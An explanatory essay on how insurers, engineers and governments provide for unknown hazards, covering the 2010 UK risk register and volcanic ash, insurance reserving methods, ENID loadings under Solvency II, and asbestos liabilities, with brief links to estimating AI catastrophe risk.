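# How insurers, engineers and governments provide for unknown hazards, and what carries over to AI risk

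## What an unknown hazard is, and the ways to provide for one

An unknown hazard is a cause of loss that a risk assessment leaves out, or whose probability or size it greatly underestimates. Insurers, engineers, bank regulators and governments cannot describe such hazards in advance, but they have routine ways of allowing for them. For example, an insurer holds more money than it expects to pay out, and an engineer makes a beam stronger than its load requires. People who try to judge the risk of a catastrophe from advanced AI also have to allow for unknown hazards, but with far less history to draw on.

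On 19 March 2010 the British Cabinet Office published a new edition of its *National Risk Register of Civil Emergencies* (2010), the public version of a classified assessment of emergencies that could strike the country within five years. Officials had consulted experts across government to get a "comprehensive picture" of possible accidents, natural events and attacks. The register covered risks as varied as pandemics, coastal floods, foot-and-mouth disease and cyber attack, but not volcanic eruptions. The next day the Icelandic volcano Eyjafjallajökull began to erupt, according to OPECST, the French parliament's office for assessing science and technology. On 14 April the eruption entered a more forceful phase, and ash drifted over Europe. British controllers stopped handling commercial flights in the affected airspace the following day, and normal flying did not resume until the night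 of 20 April, according to *A history of ash and aviation*, a timeline by Britain's Civil Aviation Authority. Airlines cancelled 100,000 flights across Europe, and the disruption directly affected more than 10 million people, according to the University of Reading (2021).

The ash could have been foreseen. In 2009, despite warnings from earth scientists, the government dropped disruption to aviation from natural disasters from its assessment (UK Parliament, *Committee publishes report on scientific advice and evidence in emergencies*, 2011). Andrew Miller, who chaired the committee that reported this, told fellow MPs that he could find nobody who admitted responsibility for the removal (Parallel Parliament, *Scientific Advice (Emergencies) Debate*, 2011). The government added volcanoes to the next edition of the public register (Cabinet Office, *Summary of the Main Changes to the National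 Risk Register*, 2012). So a hazard is unknown relative to a particular assessment, and someone who wasn't involved in that assessment may know it well.

### Four kinds of unknown

In the 2010 register, pandemic influenza was a known hazard of uncertain size. Experts agreed that another pandemic was highly probable, and the Cabinet Office estimated that it could cause between 50,000 and 750,000 additional deaths in the UK. That fifteenfold range was based on three pandemics in the previous century, the worst of which killed an estimated 228,000 people in the UK. A planner can decide how many deaths within such a range to prepare for and buy supplies to match. Britain had stockpiled enough of one antiviral drug to treat up to 80% of the population.

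An underrated hazard is a known hazard whose probability or size assessors greatly underestimated. The same register gave a new disease like SARS a low likelihood of spreading to Britain, and used the SARS outbreak in Toronto, which had 251 cases, as its measure of the possible damage. Ten years later Covid-19, caused by a related virus, infected millions of people in Britain. Underrated hazards are hard to notice because they already have an estimate, and readers can't tell from the figure alone that it is wrong.

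People also suspect some hazards that they do not model. The Cabinet Office mentioned a terrorist nuclear device in its text but left it off the chart of likelihood and impact because no such attack had ever happened. Draft guidance on uncertainty from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) describes factors that analysts have identified but have no agreed method for handling, which fits these hazards. Solar storms were in much the same position in Britain. One had taken out telegraph systems in 1859 and another had cut Quebec's power for about nine hours in 1989, but The Independent's *Government failed to act on volcanic ash threat, say MPs* reported that the national assessment included neither solar storms nor volcanic ash.

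A risk assessment leaves out any hazard that nobody has listed. One example is the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1 during a ground test in 1967. *Risk Acceptance Personality Paradigm*, Massie and Morris's paper on how NASA's managers accept risk, quotes the astronaut Frank Borman's evidence to the Senate. Engineers had studied fire in flight and had a procedure for it, which was mainly to open the cabin to the vacuum of space. Nobody had classed the ground test as hazardous, and the cabin could not be opened to a vacuum on the launch pad.

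The Government Office for Science's *Blackett Review of High Impact Low Probability Risks*, which an expert panel prepared soon after the 2011 earthquake in Japan, sorts risks by who could identify them. Some are risks that experts would identify but most people would miss, some have been identified but are poorly understood, and some are risks that most or all experts would miss. The panel judged that consulting enough specialists in a structured way could identify most risks of high impact and low probability. If that is right, most unlisted hazards resemble the volcano, in that somebody knew about them but that knowledge did not make it into the list.

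Which of the four kinds a hazard belongs to depends on how detailed the list of hazards is. Analysts had already studied loss of emergency cooling before it happened at Three Mile Island, the American reactor whose core partly melted in 1979. *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks* (Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, 2014) reports that they had left out the control room's poor diagnostic equipment, which was the main reason the accident went as far as it did. One analyst could call that an underrated hazard (loss of cooling) and another an unlisted one (poor instruments). The paper puts both in a single category, which is sensible for counting accidents afterwards, but the difference still matters to anyone setting an allowance beforehand, as a small example shows.

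### Exposure, best estimate, reserve, capital and margin

Suppose a firm insures 1,000 warehouses for 5 units of money each. Its *exposure*, which is what could be lost if a hazard strikes, is 5,000. For a government the exposure may be people, and for a software company the systems in use. The firm calculates from past claims that next year's losses have a 50% chance of being 70, a 40% chance of being 110 and a 10% chance of being 210. Its *best estimate* is the probability-weighted average of the outcomes, with nothing added for caution, which is 35 + 44 + 21 = 100.

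The firm holds 130. Of this, 100 is its *reserve*, money set aside for losses it expects on business already written. The other 30 is *capital*, which absorbs losses worse than expected. The *margin* is the amount the firm deliberately provides beyond what it calculates to be enough. If the firm wants to be able to pay in nine years out of ten, 110 is enough, and its margin is the remaining 20.

Now let the four kinds of unknown loose on the 130.

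Suppose first that the bad year comes and losses reach 210. The firm is 80 short, but it knew the odds and accepted them. It could have worked out the price of more safety and bought it.

Suppose instead that the firm underrated the bad year, and that the true probabilities are 30% for a bad year and only 30% for a good one. The best estimate should have been 128. The firm's 130 now barely covers an average year, and the firm will fail in three years out of ten while believing that it fails in one. Extra capital would help, but the firm's own calculation gives it no reason to raise any.

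The percentage method does not work for a suspected hazard that nobody has modelled. Suppose the managers hear that tenants have begun to store a new type of battery, with no history of claims. Battery fires enter the calculation at zero, and adding 30% to zero gives zero, so the managers would have to add a lump sum by judgement. For an unlisted hazard, they would not have even a rumour to act on. The only upper limit they can put on the loss is the exposure of 5,000, about 38 times what they hold. This limit is still useful because the firm can calculate it without knowing what might go wrong.

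Insurance money has an advantage over most other provisions for unknown hazards because it pays for damage from any cause the policy covers, whereas antiviral drugs, for example, are no use against volcanic ash.

### Five responses

The first of five broad responses is to hold money, as the firm does with its 30 of capital. This works only for losses that money can compensate for, up to the amount held.

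Another way is to add strength or slack, such as a thicker beam, a spare pump or three unassigned weeks in a schedule. The extra capacity can absorb a load from any source, provided it is a type of load the designers considered. Adding such margins can be impractical. Massie and Morris observe that some space programmes cannot carry large ones, in mass or money, so they design for the dangers they know and find out about the rest later.

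The response to the ash was to limit exposure. In April 2010, the worldwide guidance for pilots was to "avoid, avoid, avoid" ash at any concentration. Such an instruction requires no estimate of how much ash an engine can take, but its burden grows with what people must give up to obey it. The airline industry's trade body put the loss at £130 million a day. Better knowledge ended the closure. In five days of conference calls, the CAA, other regulators and the engine makers gathered enough data to settle on a safe limit of 2 milligrams of ash per cubic metre of air, and aircraft could then fly through the thinner parts of the cloud.

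A firm can also pass the loss on. The warehouse insurer might pay a larger insurer to bear everything above 130, and in the year when losses reach 210, the larger insurer would pay 80. For losses too big for any private company, a government can provide a *backstop*, a promise to pay part of the losses above the level that private insurers will bear. The party taking on the loss has more money and must decide what to charge, but the transfer does not make the hazard any better understood.

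The last response is to search for the hazard. The Government Office for Science recommends red teaming, in which a group looks for the weak points of a system or plan, and panels drawn from many disciplines, whose members feel free to speak candidly. It warns that experts shy away from ideas their colleagues would think improbable, that some risks fall between two specialities, and that organisations may ignore a problem that looks too complex. Of the five responses, only searching turns one kind of unknown into another. In Britain, volcanic ash has gone from an overlooked hazard to one with an estimated probability. The UK government's *Transport hazard summary volcanic eruptions* now cites research that gives a 20% chance, in any ten years, of an eruption that sends an ash plume over northern Europe. But a finding has to reach the people who keep the list of risks. Earth scientists had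 in effect already found the ash hazard before 2010, when the government's chief scientific adviser had no direct part in the national assessment.

Listing a hazard does not settle how much to provide for it, either. IFSEC Global, a security trade publication, reported that half of the companies with significant problems from the closed airspace had not had the risk on their registers. Those that had listed it had generally planned for a week at most. The main closure lasted nearly a week, so a slightly longer eruption would have exceeded their plans too. Other hazards are on every list but still go without provision because they seem unlikely or because protection is expensive. Chatham House's *Preparing for High-impact, Low-probability Events* counts certain floods, hurricanes and earthquakes among them. Making an allowance for unknown hazards would not fix this failure to act on known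 ones.

### Surviving a surprise and estimating its probability

None of the first four responses requires an estimate of how probable a surprise is. The firm with 130 can survive an unlisted loss of 30 in an average year without knowing how often such a loss occurs. Most of the practices that insurers, engineers and governments use are of this type. They cover the cost of a surprise or help people live through it.

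An estimate of catastrophic risk from AI is a probability, and if it leaves out causes nobody has thought of, it is too low by an unknown amount. A few authors have published figures for unforeseen existential risk, but most of the older practices were never designed to produce such a number. Benjamin and his co-authors come closest, in their work on systems such as spacecraft and reactors, which must keep the probability of disaster below a stated limit. The usual evidence is a *probabilistic risk assessment*, which lists accident sequences, gives each a probability and adds them up. As Massie and Morris put it, "whatever an assessor doesn't know cannot be included in the model". Benjamin and colleagues therefore want to add a probability for unknown and underappreciated risks to the total before comparing it with the limit. They concede that nobody can evaluate that contribution precisely,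 and they infer its rough size from the accident records of earlier systems, including the Space Shuttle.

Whether we can infer a probability from an existing allowance depends on where the allowance came from. If prudent people hold 30% extra, for example, they may or may not put surprises at about 30%. Three questions help to find the origin of any such allowance.

*What is the allowance a multiple of?* The firm's 130 is 1.3 times its best estimate of 100, which gives an allowance of 30 in capital. Suppose the firm fits sprinklers everywhere and the best estimate falls to 50. The same rule now gives an allowance of only 15, although the firm has learned nothing about unlisted hazards and they are as dangerous as before. If the allowance were a multiple of the exposure, it would have stayed the same.

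Planners sometimes choose the multiple to fit a budget rather than the evidence. British planners prepared for a flu pandemic that would kill 2% of those infected, a rate taken from 1918. Bird flu kills a far larger share of the people it infects, but witnesses told Miller's committee that the health service could not plan for anything so severe. According to Parallel Parliament's report of Miller's speech, the committee worried that the planners had based the figure on what they needed to decide about spending, not on the best evidence. A figure chosen that way may be a reasonable basis for buying drugs, but it is poor evidence of how likely a worse pandemic is.

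Ten years of accounts would help show whether the warehouse firm's allowance is too small. If the chance of a ruinous year is 10%, as the firm believes, and the years are independent, it has a 35% chance of avoiding one for ten years. If the true chance is 30%, that falls to under 3%. Ten years of records reveal much less about rarer events. If the yearly chance is believed to be 1 in 200 but is really 1 in 50, the probability of ten quiet years is 82% rather than 95%, so a quiet decade does little to show which figure is right. People who manage rare dangers therefore look for smaller signs. The Government Office for Science wants departments to review near misses, in which a significant risk almost materialised. The NRC's final guidance deals with what a model leaves out partly through monitoring, feedback and corrective action once a plant is running.

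## Setting insurance reserves for claims not yet reported and events not in the data

When an insurer closes its accounts for the year, it already owes money for accidents it has not heard about. A worker who hurt her back in December may not claim until March, and a surgeon's mistake may not be discovered for five years. The insurer has to set money aside for these claims, in a part of the reserve that actuaries call *IBNR* (incurred but not reported). Nobody can identify the individual claims, but their total is often quite predictable, because late claims in past years are a good guide to late claims in this one. The same methods give a figure of zero for a cause of loss that nobody has recognised, so insurers have had to find another way to add an amount for it.

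### Projecting late claims from past ones

The *chain-ladder method* uses the past growth of payments to estimate how much a firm still has to pay on old policies. Suppose a firm sells one-year policies and normally finishes paying claims on each year's policies after three years. The table gives the running total it has paid on policies from each of the last three years.

| Policy year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
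|---|---|---|---|
| First | 100 | 150 | 165 |
| Second | 110 | 165 | |
| Third | 120 | | |

Between the first and second columns, total payments on the first two policy years grew from 210 to 315, a factor of 1.5. Only the first policy year has reached the third column, and it grew from 150 to 165, a factor of 1.1. The firm applies these factors to the unfinished rows. The second policy year should end at 165 × 1.1 = 181.5, which leaves 16.5 to pay. The third should end at 120 × 1.5 × 1.1 = 198, which leaves 78, so the reserve is 16.5 + 78 = 94.5.

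That sum covers everything the firm still has to pay, including reported claims it has not settled. If its claims handlers expect to pay 60 on those claims, IBNR is the remaining 34.5.

The chain ladder is least reliable for the newest row, which has only one figure. If a few large claims happened to settle early and first-year payments came to 240 instead of 120, the method would double that year's reserve to 156, even though the early settlements may mean that less remains to pay. The *Bornhuetter-Ferguson method* avoids this by using the loss the firm expected before any claims arrived. Suppose the firm charged 250 in premiums each year and expected to pay out 80%, or 200. The growth factors imply that after one year it has usually paid 1/1.65 of the final cost, or about 60.6%. The remaining 39.4% of the expected 200 is 78.8. For the second policy year, 9.1% remains, or 18.2, so the total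 reserve is 97.

This method puts the cost of the third policy year at 120 + 78.8 = 198.8, a weighted average of the chain ladder's 198 and the prior 200, with 60.6% of the weight on the chain ladder. That weight grows as a policy year ages. If first-year payments had been 240, the reserve would still have been 78.8. The method is therefore much steadier than the chain ladder, but it depends on the 80% being about right. Dreksler, Allen and colleagues (2015), a working party of British actuaries, describe both methods as part of current practice in *Solvency II Technical Provisions for General Insurers*.

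### A cause that has produced no claims

Suppose that the firm's customers have all been using a flooring glue that slowly damages the lungs, and nobody knows it. The firm has paid nothing for glue injuries, so multiplying by 1.5 and 1.1 still gives zero. The expected loss in the Bornhuetter-Ferguson method also includes nothing for glue, because the firm arrived at its 80% by studying fires, falls and other perils it had priced.

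When doctors make the connection, the claims will not follow the pattern in the table. Suppose the firm has sold these policies for twenty years and glue claims cost 20 for each policy year. The total is 400, more than four times the reserve. Seventeen of the twenty policy years are too old to be in the table, and the firm holds nothing for them because it thought it had finished paying. The chain ladder assumes that what a firm still owes on a policy year depends on that year's age, but the glue claims depend on the date of a medical discovery, which is the same for every policy year. Asbestos claims reached insurers this way, decades after the policies were sold.

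The discovery also distorts later estimates. If the firm pays all the glue claims in the following year, the second row of the table ends at 201.5 instead of 181.5, and the third row reaches 200 instead of 180. The growth factors rise to about 1.56 and 1.16. Suppose the firm's newest policies exclude glue and have claims of 130 in their first year. The chain ladder now projects a final cost of 236 for them, compared with 214.5 under the old factors, because it treats a one-off discovery as part of the normal growth in claims as policies age. The actuary can avoid this by removing the glue claims, but then the data again contain no sign that such a discovery can happen.

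A new cause also undoes the pooling that insurance relies on. If an insurer has 1,000 policies, each with a 1% chance of a claim of 1, its average cost is 10. If the claims are independent, the standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, is about 3, and the insurer will rarely pay more than 20. If instead a single hidden cause would trigger every policy at once, and there is a 1% chance that it exists, the average cost is still 10, but the insurer will pay either nothing or 1,000. The Prudential Regulation Authority warns about this in *SS5/14* (2014), its statement of what it expects from Britain's general insurers when they model their capital. Recent years of liability claims may contain too few catastrophes that trigger many policies at once, so a model built on those years alone leaves the possibility out.

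### The duty to weigh outcomes that the data lack

Solvency II, the European Union's rulebook for insurers' finances, requires insurers to calculate a best estimate, which is the average of all possible outcomes, weighted by probability and adjusted for interest. Britain kept this requirement after it left the EU. Earlier British accounting rules called for reserves for what was "reasonably foreseeable", a smaller set of outcomes. The best estimate must also include outcomes that no insurer has experienced. For example, a 1% chance that the glue is harmful and will cost 400 adds 4 to the best estimate. Actuaries call such outcomes *events not in data* (ENID) and the amount they add for them an ENID loading.

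The 4 is part of the average, not a margin added to it. If the glue proves harmful, the firm will owe 400 but have only 4 in reserve, and the remaining 396 must come from its capital.

Not everyone accepted that Solvency II called for a separate loading. Dreksler and colleagues note that neither the directive nor the draft rules under it mention one. In 2009 the committee of European insurance supervisors advised that any model built on history averages only outcomes like those in the history, so actuaries must use judgement to add the rest. But the instructions for a 2010 trial run of the new rules suggested that the chain ladder can sometimes allow for all possible scenarios implicitly. This is plausible for a very long history, which may include several past surprises whose cost has raised the growth factors, but it can't be true of a table with three rows. The working party therefore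 defined the loading as a "balancing amount", the amount needed to bring a particular firm's estimate to an average over all outcomes. On that definition, two firms with identical policies may need different loadings because one has already included more in its estimate. The loading can even be negative, since favourable events, such as a helpful court ruling, may also be missing from the data.

In the version of its statement in force since 31 December 2024, the Prudential Regulation Authority tells British firms that projecting from history alone is unlikely to meet the requirement, and that they should take ENID into account. It calls a simple percentage uplift without justification "not an adequate method". A firm that removes outliers from its data must allow for them unless it has shown that nothing similar could happen again. This rule would apply to the glue claims.

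The regulator prefers the term ENID to the older "binary events" and "extreme events" because an event can be missing from the data without being rare. A flood with a one-in-ten chance of happening each year has a 73% chance of being absent from three years of records. Tools that firms buy can also leave gaps. In the regulator's example, an insurer that uses an outside supplier's earthquake model must check that its own calculations also cover the tsunami an earthquake might cause. Leaving out the tsunami would be the same kind of omission as the volcano in the British risk register.

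### Lloyd's three approaches

The regulator does not prescribe a formula. The best-known suggestions came from Lloyd's, the London market in which many syndicates sell insurance. It issued them as guidance in 2010, while the syndicates were preparing for Solvency II.

One way to set a loading, or extra reserve, for surprises is to count those of the past 30 or 40 years, such as asbestos, pollution, tainted blood products and silicone implants, and measure each one's cost as a share of reserves. If there were three in 30 years and each cost 20% of reserves, the average cost would be 0.1 × 20%, or 2% of reserves a year. This method has the advantage of using real surprises, but three are too few to give a precise average. If surprises strike at random, a count of three in 30 years is compatible with a long-run average of about 0.6 to 8.8 per 30 years (the usual 95% range), which gives a loading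 of 0.4% to 5.8% a year. The count also leaves out any cause that is already doing harm but has not yet surfaced.

Another method is to list scenarios and give each a probability and a cost. Lloyd's offered examples that included nanotechnology, the sweetener aspartame, a change in how courts set damages, a tsunami in Florida and "unexpected volcanic eruptions". If a firm gives one scenario a 1% chance of costing 300 and another a 0.5% chance of costing 400, it adds 3 to the reserve for the first and 2 for the second. Lloyd's thought it almost impossible to assign realistic probabilities, and a list can never cover all possible outcomes.

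Dreksler and colleagues still recommend the exercise. They would bring together the underwriters who sold the policies, the claims managers, the actuaries and the people who buy reinsurance, and ask them what could change the payments. The meeting gives the firm a figure to compare with a formula's result, and its minutes are evidence for a regulator who wants a justification. A firm that sells only annual policies, and agrees each one no more than a month before cover begins, needs to consider new accidents only over the next 13 months. There is no such limit for old policies, because a new kind of claim may emerge from cover that ended long ago.

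Lloyd's favoured a percentage uplift. This method assumes that an actuary's estimate is an average over only the realistically foreseeable outcomes, and scales it up to an average over all outcomes. In 2010 Lloyd's proposed that syndicates use this method unless a better one emerged. In the revised 2011 text, which the working party reprints, Lloyd's only encourages it, and adds that firms should document their method well.

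Sources differ on how large an allowance Lloyd's expected. *ENID Loading* (Kirk and Krvavych, 2016) gives an indicative result of 3–5%, and Jerome Kirk had worked on the guidance. The 2010 document gives 2–5% for claims on future cover and 5–10% for claims on past events. Its worked accounts for the end of 2008 add £263 million for unseen events to about £10.6 billion of expected claims on future cover, an increase of 2.5%.

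### Working out the uplift

Lloyd's published no formula for the uplift, so actuaries supplied one. *Binary Events Loading for Solvency II Technical Provisions* (Krvavych, 2015) sets out the derivation, which assumes that the final cost is *lognormal*, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. Such a cost can't fall below zero but can run far above its average. Its spread depends on σ, the standard deviation of the logarithm. About two outcomes in three fall between 0.74 and 1.35 times the median when σ is 0.3, and between 0.45 and 2.23 times the median when σ is 0.8.

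Let *p* be the share of outcomes that the data represent, counting from the cheapest. Then

uplift = *p* / Φ(Φ⁻¹(*p*) − σ) − 1

where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard bell-curve variable falls below *x*, and Φ⁻¹ runs the same calculation backwards.

Suppose the data represent everything below the 99th percentile and σ is 0.8. The 99th percentile of the bell curve is 2.326. Subtracting 0.8 gives 1.526, and a bell-curve variable falls below 1.526 with probability 0.9365. The cheapest 99% of outcomes therefore supply 93.65% of the true average, and the worst 1% supply the other 6.35%. An actuary who sees only the cheapest 99% will calculate an average of 0.9365 / 0.99, or 94.6% of the true one, so the estimate needs an uplift of 5.7%. With σ at 0.3, the same steps give an uplift of 1.2%. Applied to the reserve of 94.5, the two uplifts add 5.4 and 1.1.

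Lloyd's worked through a real case of workplace injury claims at its *Solvency II Internal Model SCR & TP workshop* (2011). It fitted a lognormal curve with σ = 0.89 to the syndicates' results, cut it off at the 99.5th percentile and got an uplift of 4.83%. The formula above gives 4.3%. The figures differ because Lloyd's in effect counted the worst 0.5% of outcomes as costing nothing, when it should have left them out of the average. Kirk and Krvavych found that this shortcut can overstate the loading by 65% to 350% when the data extend only to a 1-in-20-year event.

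Lloyd's then made a larger judgement about older policies. The 4.83% applied to the whole cost of a policy year, and syndicates had already paid most of that cost for the older years. For 1993 policies, adding 4.83% of the whole cost would have increased the small remaining reserve by 90%. Lloyd's therefore reduced the uplift by 15% for each year of a policy's age, which brought the 1993 increase down to 5.7%. A reduction is reasonable for most claims, since fewer surprises remain as files close. But the glue would affect the 1993 policies as much as any others, and the 15% is a judgement with no support from the curve.

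### Testing the uplift

The uplift is very sensitive to how much of the curve the data are supposed to represent.

| Share of outcomes the data represent | Uplift if σ is 0.3 | Uplift if σ is 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.3% | 18.6% |
| 99% | 1.2% | 5.7% |
| 99.5% | 0.65% | 3.4% |

The highest figure is nearly thirty times the lowest, and there is little evidence for choosing between the rows. Lloyd's suggested 99.5% to match the 1-in-200-year standard for capital. With twenty years of records, 95% could be a more natural choice. To pick a row, the actuary must already have a view of how much is missing from the data, which the calculation was supposed to estimate.

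An actuary who estimates σ from data that lack the worst outcomes will set it too low, because those data vary less than the full range of outcomes. Krvavych corrected for this and calculated that, when the data represent 95% of outcomes and their standard deviation is half their average, the exact uplift is 11.1%, compared with 8.0% from the simple formula.

The shape of the curve matters even more. Actuaries often describe very large losses with a Pareto curve, which has a fatter tail than the lognormal. The lower the curve's tail index, the fatter its tail. If the data represent 99% of outcomes, a Pareto curve with an index of 2 gives an uplift of 10%, and one with an index of 1.5 gives 26%. At an index of 1 or less, the average is infinite and no uplift is large enough. An actuary whose records stop at the 99th percentile has little evidence for deciding which of these curves is right.

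All of these tests assume that the missing outcomes belong to the same curve as the recorded ones. That is plausible for underrated hazards. A firm with ten years of storm claims has probably not seen its worst storm, and a curve through the smaller storms gives some idea of the larger ones. The assumption is not plausible for the glue. Its 1% chance of costing 400 adds 4 to the best estimate, however steady or erratic the firm's other claims have been. The formula adds 1.1 if those claims are steady and 5.4 if they are erratic, so it would be right only by luck. If the firm dropped its most erratic customers, σ and the loading would fall, although every remaining customer used the same glue. The firm that fitted sprinklers had the same problem with its capital.

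A class's volatility, σ, may be a rough sign of how exposed it is to new causes of claims. In Kirk and Krvavych's table of typical volatility, motor damage claims vary by 10–12% around their average, and asbestos and other slow liability claims by 25–70%. The more volatile classes tend to be the slower ones, which leave more time for something unexpected to emerge. Nobody has shown that the relationship is close enough to use in setting a reserve.

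### How practitioners defend the loading

In Kirk's account of how the loading began, actuaries in 2009 were in "a flat spin" about the new requirement. He thought that they had to do something simple that they could explain, and that better methods would follow. Before anyone had calculated a figure, he expected it to be small: "surely it can't be a big number".

He argues that most of the serious reserving failures of the past, including those at Lloyd's in the late 1980s and 1990s, came from events of this kind, so an actuary who leaves them out has not done the job, even if they are hard to estimate. This is a good argument against a loading of zero, which is also an estimate and, for most firms, a worse one than 3%. The argument is much less helpful for choosing between 3% and 10%.

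Kirk and Krvavych also conclude that the later mathematics confirms the original Lloyd's figures as sensible, but their own results give this only qualified support. They note that many actuaries assume a lognormal curve and believe they can foresee events up to a 1-in-200-year level. Together, these beliefs imply a loading below 0.75% for reserves of ordinary volatility. A 3% loading at the 1-in-200 level would require a lognormal σ of about 0.75, or volatility of 87%, which is higher than any in their table. A class with 15% volatility needs a 3% loading only if the actuary can foresee nothing worse than a 1-in-12-year event, and a 5% loading only if the limit is 1 in 8. Those limits are plausible for a firm with a decade of data, but the firm should then state them and not claim 1-in-200 foresight elsewhere in its accounts.

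This sort of cross-check is probably the formula's best use. It cannot discover how much is missing, but it can expose a firm whose loading contradicts its other assumptions. It also suggests what the Prudential Regulation Authority could reasonably accept as a justification: a stated limit on what the firm can foresee, a curve that matches the one in its capital model, and a list of scenarios that comes to a similar total. The regulator does not let firms justify the assumptions in their capital models solely by calling them industry standard, and a 3% loading that a firm chose because its competitors use 3% would have no better support. (Bank supervisors face a related problem when they add capital for errors in a bank's own models.)

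It is very hard to tell afterwards whether a loading was large enough. Lloyd's expected checks against data to be extremely difficult, and suggested comparing the loading with experts' scenarios instead. Pooling many insurers' records helps less than one might hope, because a cause like the glue hits them all in the same year, so the pooled records still contain only one surprise. An outsider also cannot infer the probability of a loss from the loading alone. A loading of 4% of reserves equals the expected loss from a 1% chance of losing four times the reserve, but also from a 40% chance of losing a tenth of it, which most firms would survive.

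## Estimating a hidden liability once it has surfaced: asbestos

Asbestos is one of the past surprises that Lloyd's suggested its syndicates count. Insurers sold most of the affected policies before 1986 and were still paying about $1.8 billion a year on them in 2024. Published estimates of the cost go back to the 1990s, so they give a rare chance to check how well actuaries can measure a hazard once everybody knows about it. The actuaries did badly, as the best-known estimate of what US insurers will eventually pay has risen from $40 billion in 1997 to $100 billion today.

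### How the liability built up

Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that resists fire, heat and corrosion. Manufacturers put it into some 3,000 products, from pipe insulation to brake linings, and more than 100 million Americans worked around it during the twentieth century. The fibres barely break down, so they stay in the lungs of anyone who inhales them. *Overview of Asbestos Claims Issues and Trends* (Biggs, Bhagavatula and colleagues, 2007) gives the average delay between first exposure and illness as 10 to 30 years for lung cancer, 20 to 40 for asbestosis (scarring of the lungs) and 30 to 40 for mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs that usually kills within two years. American use peaked in 1973, so a worker who first handled asbestos that year and later developed mesothelioma would typically have fallen ill between 2003 and 2013.

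Manufacturers had bought general liability insurance, which pays when a firm harms other people. Nearly all of it was *occurrence* cover, under which a policy for 1960 paid for any injury that occurred in 1960, however late the claim came. The insurer could therefore never be sure that it had received the last claim under that policy.

For decades this hardly mattered, because sick workers claimed workers' compensation, which had fixed benefits. Then in 1973 a federal appeals court held in *Borel v. Fibreboard* that manufacturers were liable if they knew of the danger and failed to warn the people who used their products. Each manufacturer could owe all of a worker's damages unless it could show which part of the injury it caused.

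The manufacturers turned to their insurers, and courts had to decide when an injury that takes thirty years to develop "occurs". Cross and Doucette's *Measurement of Asbestos Bodily Injury Liabilities* sets out the competing answers. Suppose a man breathed asbestos from 1955 to 1965 and fell ill in 1985. If the injury occurred when doctors could first diagnose it, only the 1985 policy pays. If it occurred while he was breathing the dust, the eleven policies from 1955 to 1965 pay. If it continued from first exposure to diagnosis, all 31 policies from 1955 to 1985 can be required to pay. Most courts chose this last answer, which made the most insurance money available.

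Other legal questions mattered as much, and medical knowledge could not help an actuary answer them. *Reserving for Asbestos Liabilities*, by Madigan and Metzner, describes a hypothetical firm that made insulation for ten years and has paid $100 million in compensation to 1,000 installers and $150 million in legal costs. Each year's policy pays up to $5 million in compensation for harm done by products, with legal costs on top. Spread evenly, the compensation comes to $10 million a year, so the insurers pay half of it, or $50 million, and up to $150 million of the legal costs. If the 1,000 claimants had instead worked at the firm's own plants, the insurers could owe the full $250 million, because many policies had no yearly limit for injuries on the premises. But if the firm had also agreed to bear the first $500,000 of each claim, and a court treated each worker as a separate claim, the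 insurers would probably owe nothing, since the average claim is only $100,000.

### What people knew, and when

British factory inspectors noted the harm from asbestos in 1898, according to *Timeline knowledge of asbestos health hazards*, compiled by the law firm Lipsitz Ponterio. In 1918 Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the insurer Prudential, reported that life insurers "generally declined" asbestos workers. A foreman at a Massachusetts asbestos plant filed the first official American compensation claim in 1927, according to *Toward an Asbestos Ban in the United States*.

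Proof that asbestos caused cancer took longer. *Pott and the prospects for prevention*, a lecture on the causes of cancer, recounts that doctors paid little attention to a single case of lung cancer in a man with asbestosis, published in 1935. In 1949 a British study found lung cancer in 13.2% of autopsies on people with asbestosis, but in only 1.3% of autopsies on people with silicosis, another dust disease. The epidemiologist Richard Doll provided the proof in 1955 with a study of 113 men who had worked with asbestos for at least twenty years. *Asbestos, Smoking and Lung Cancer* reports that 11 of them died of lung cancer, compared with 0.8 expected from national death rates. Germany had been compensating asbestosis patients for lung cancer since 1943. By 1964 the link with mesothelioma was also well enough known for the New York Academy of Sciences to hold a conference on the biological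 effects of asbestos.

Life insurers were turning asbestos workers away half a century before *Borel*, so asbestos was not an unlisted hazard for the insurance industry as a whole. Liability insurers, however, went on covering the manufacturers. A liability underwriter in 1950 underrated the disease and completely missed that its cost could reach a liability policy. After 1973 the lawsuits were public too, and the industry's remaining mistakes were in estimating how large the liability would be.

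### Counting workers and policies

The chain ladder fails for asbestos as it failed for the glue. A payment to one manufacturer may also belong to thirty policy years at once, so it has no row in the table. Actuaries had to start from the people who had breathed the dust:

cost = workers exposed × share who fall ill × share who claim × cost per claim

Suppose 100,000 people worked with a firm's products and 2% of them will develop mesothelioma. If half of those 2,000 people claim and each claim costs $1 million, the firm will pay $1 billion. If lawyers' advertising leads 80% of them to claim instead, the cost rises to $1.6 billion, although the number of people who fall ill is the same.

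The medical part of this calculation is the most reliable. *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers* modelled the risk by time since first exposure, using records of 17,800 insulation workers, among whom researchers had counted 236 mesotheliomas up to the age of 80. In the usual form of the model, the yearly risk grows with roughly the third or fourth power of that time, so it is 8 to 16 times as high after forty years as after twenty. A forecaster who knows how many people started work in each year can project deaths decades ahead.

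It was much harder to forecast who would claim. Claims rose from 25,973 in 1993 to 101,506 in 2001 (Bhagavatula, *Asbestos Reserving Issues*, 2010). Mesothelioma and other cancers accounted for only 3,330 of the increase, so even a perfect forecast of cancer would have missed 96% of it. The rest came from people with non-malignant conditions, most of whom, as Biggs and colleagues note, showed no sign of impairment. The number of these claims depended more on advertising and mass X-ray screening than on disease. The cost per claim also rose. Mesothelioma payments averaged "well over five hundred thousand dollars" when Cross and Doucette wrote in 1997, and typically exceeded $1 million ten years later.

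An insurer also needs to know how much of a manufacturer's bill its policies will pay. Cross and Doucette project each manufacturer's total, spread it over the years of cover, and work out how much falls within each policy's limits. Suppose a manufacturer will pay $200 million over 20 years of cover, or $10 million a year. For five of those years, an insurer sold it policies that cover the part of each year's losses between $5 million and $15 million. The insurer owes $5 million for each of the five years, or $25 million. If the manufacturer's total is $400 million, the insurer owes $50 million. It owes the same amount if the total is $800 million, because its policies are exhausted. If the total is only $100 million, it owes nothing.

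This *exposure-based* method gives a firm upper limit for each policy that has a yearly cap. But it is slow, because a large insurer may have 500 or 1,000 customers with possible asbestos claims. Cross and Doucette therefore model a sample that includes most of the largest defendants and extrapolate to the rest.

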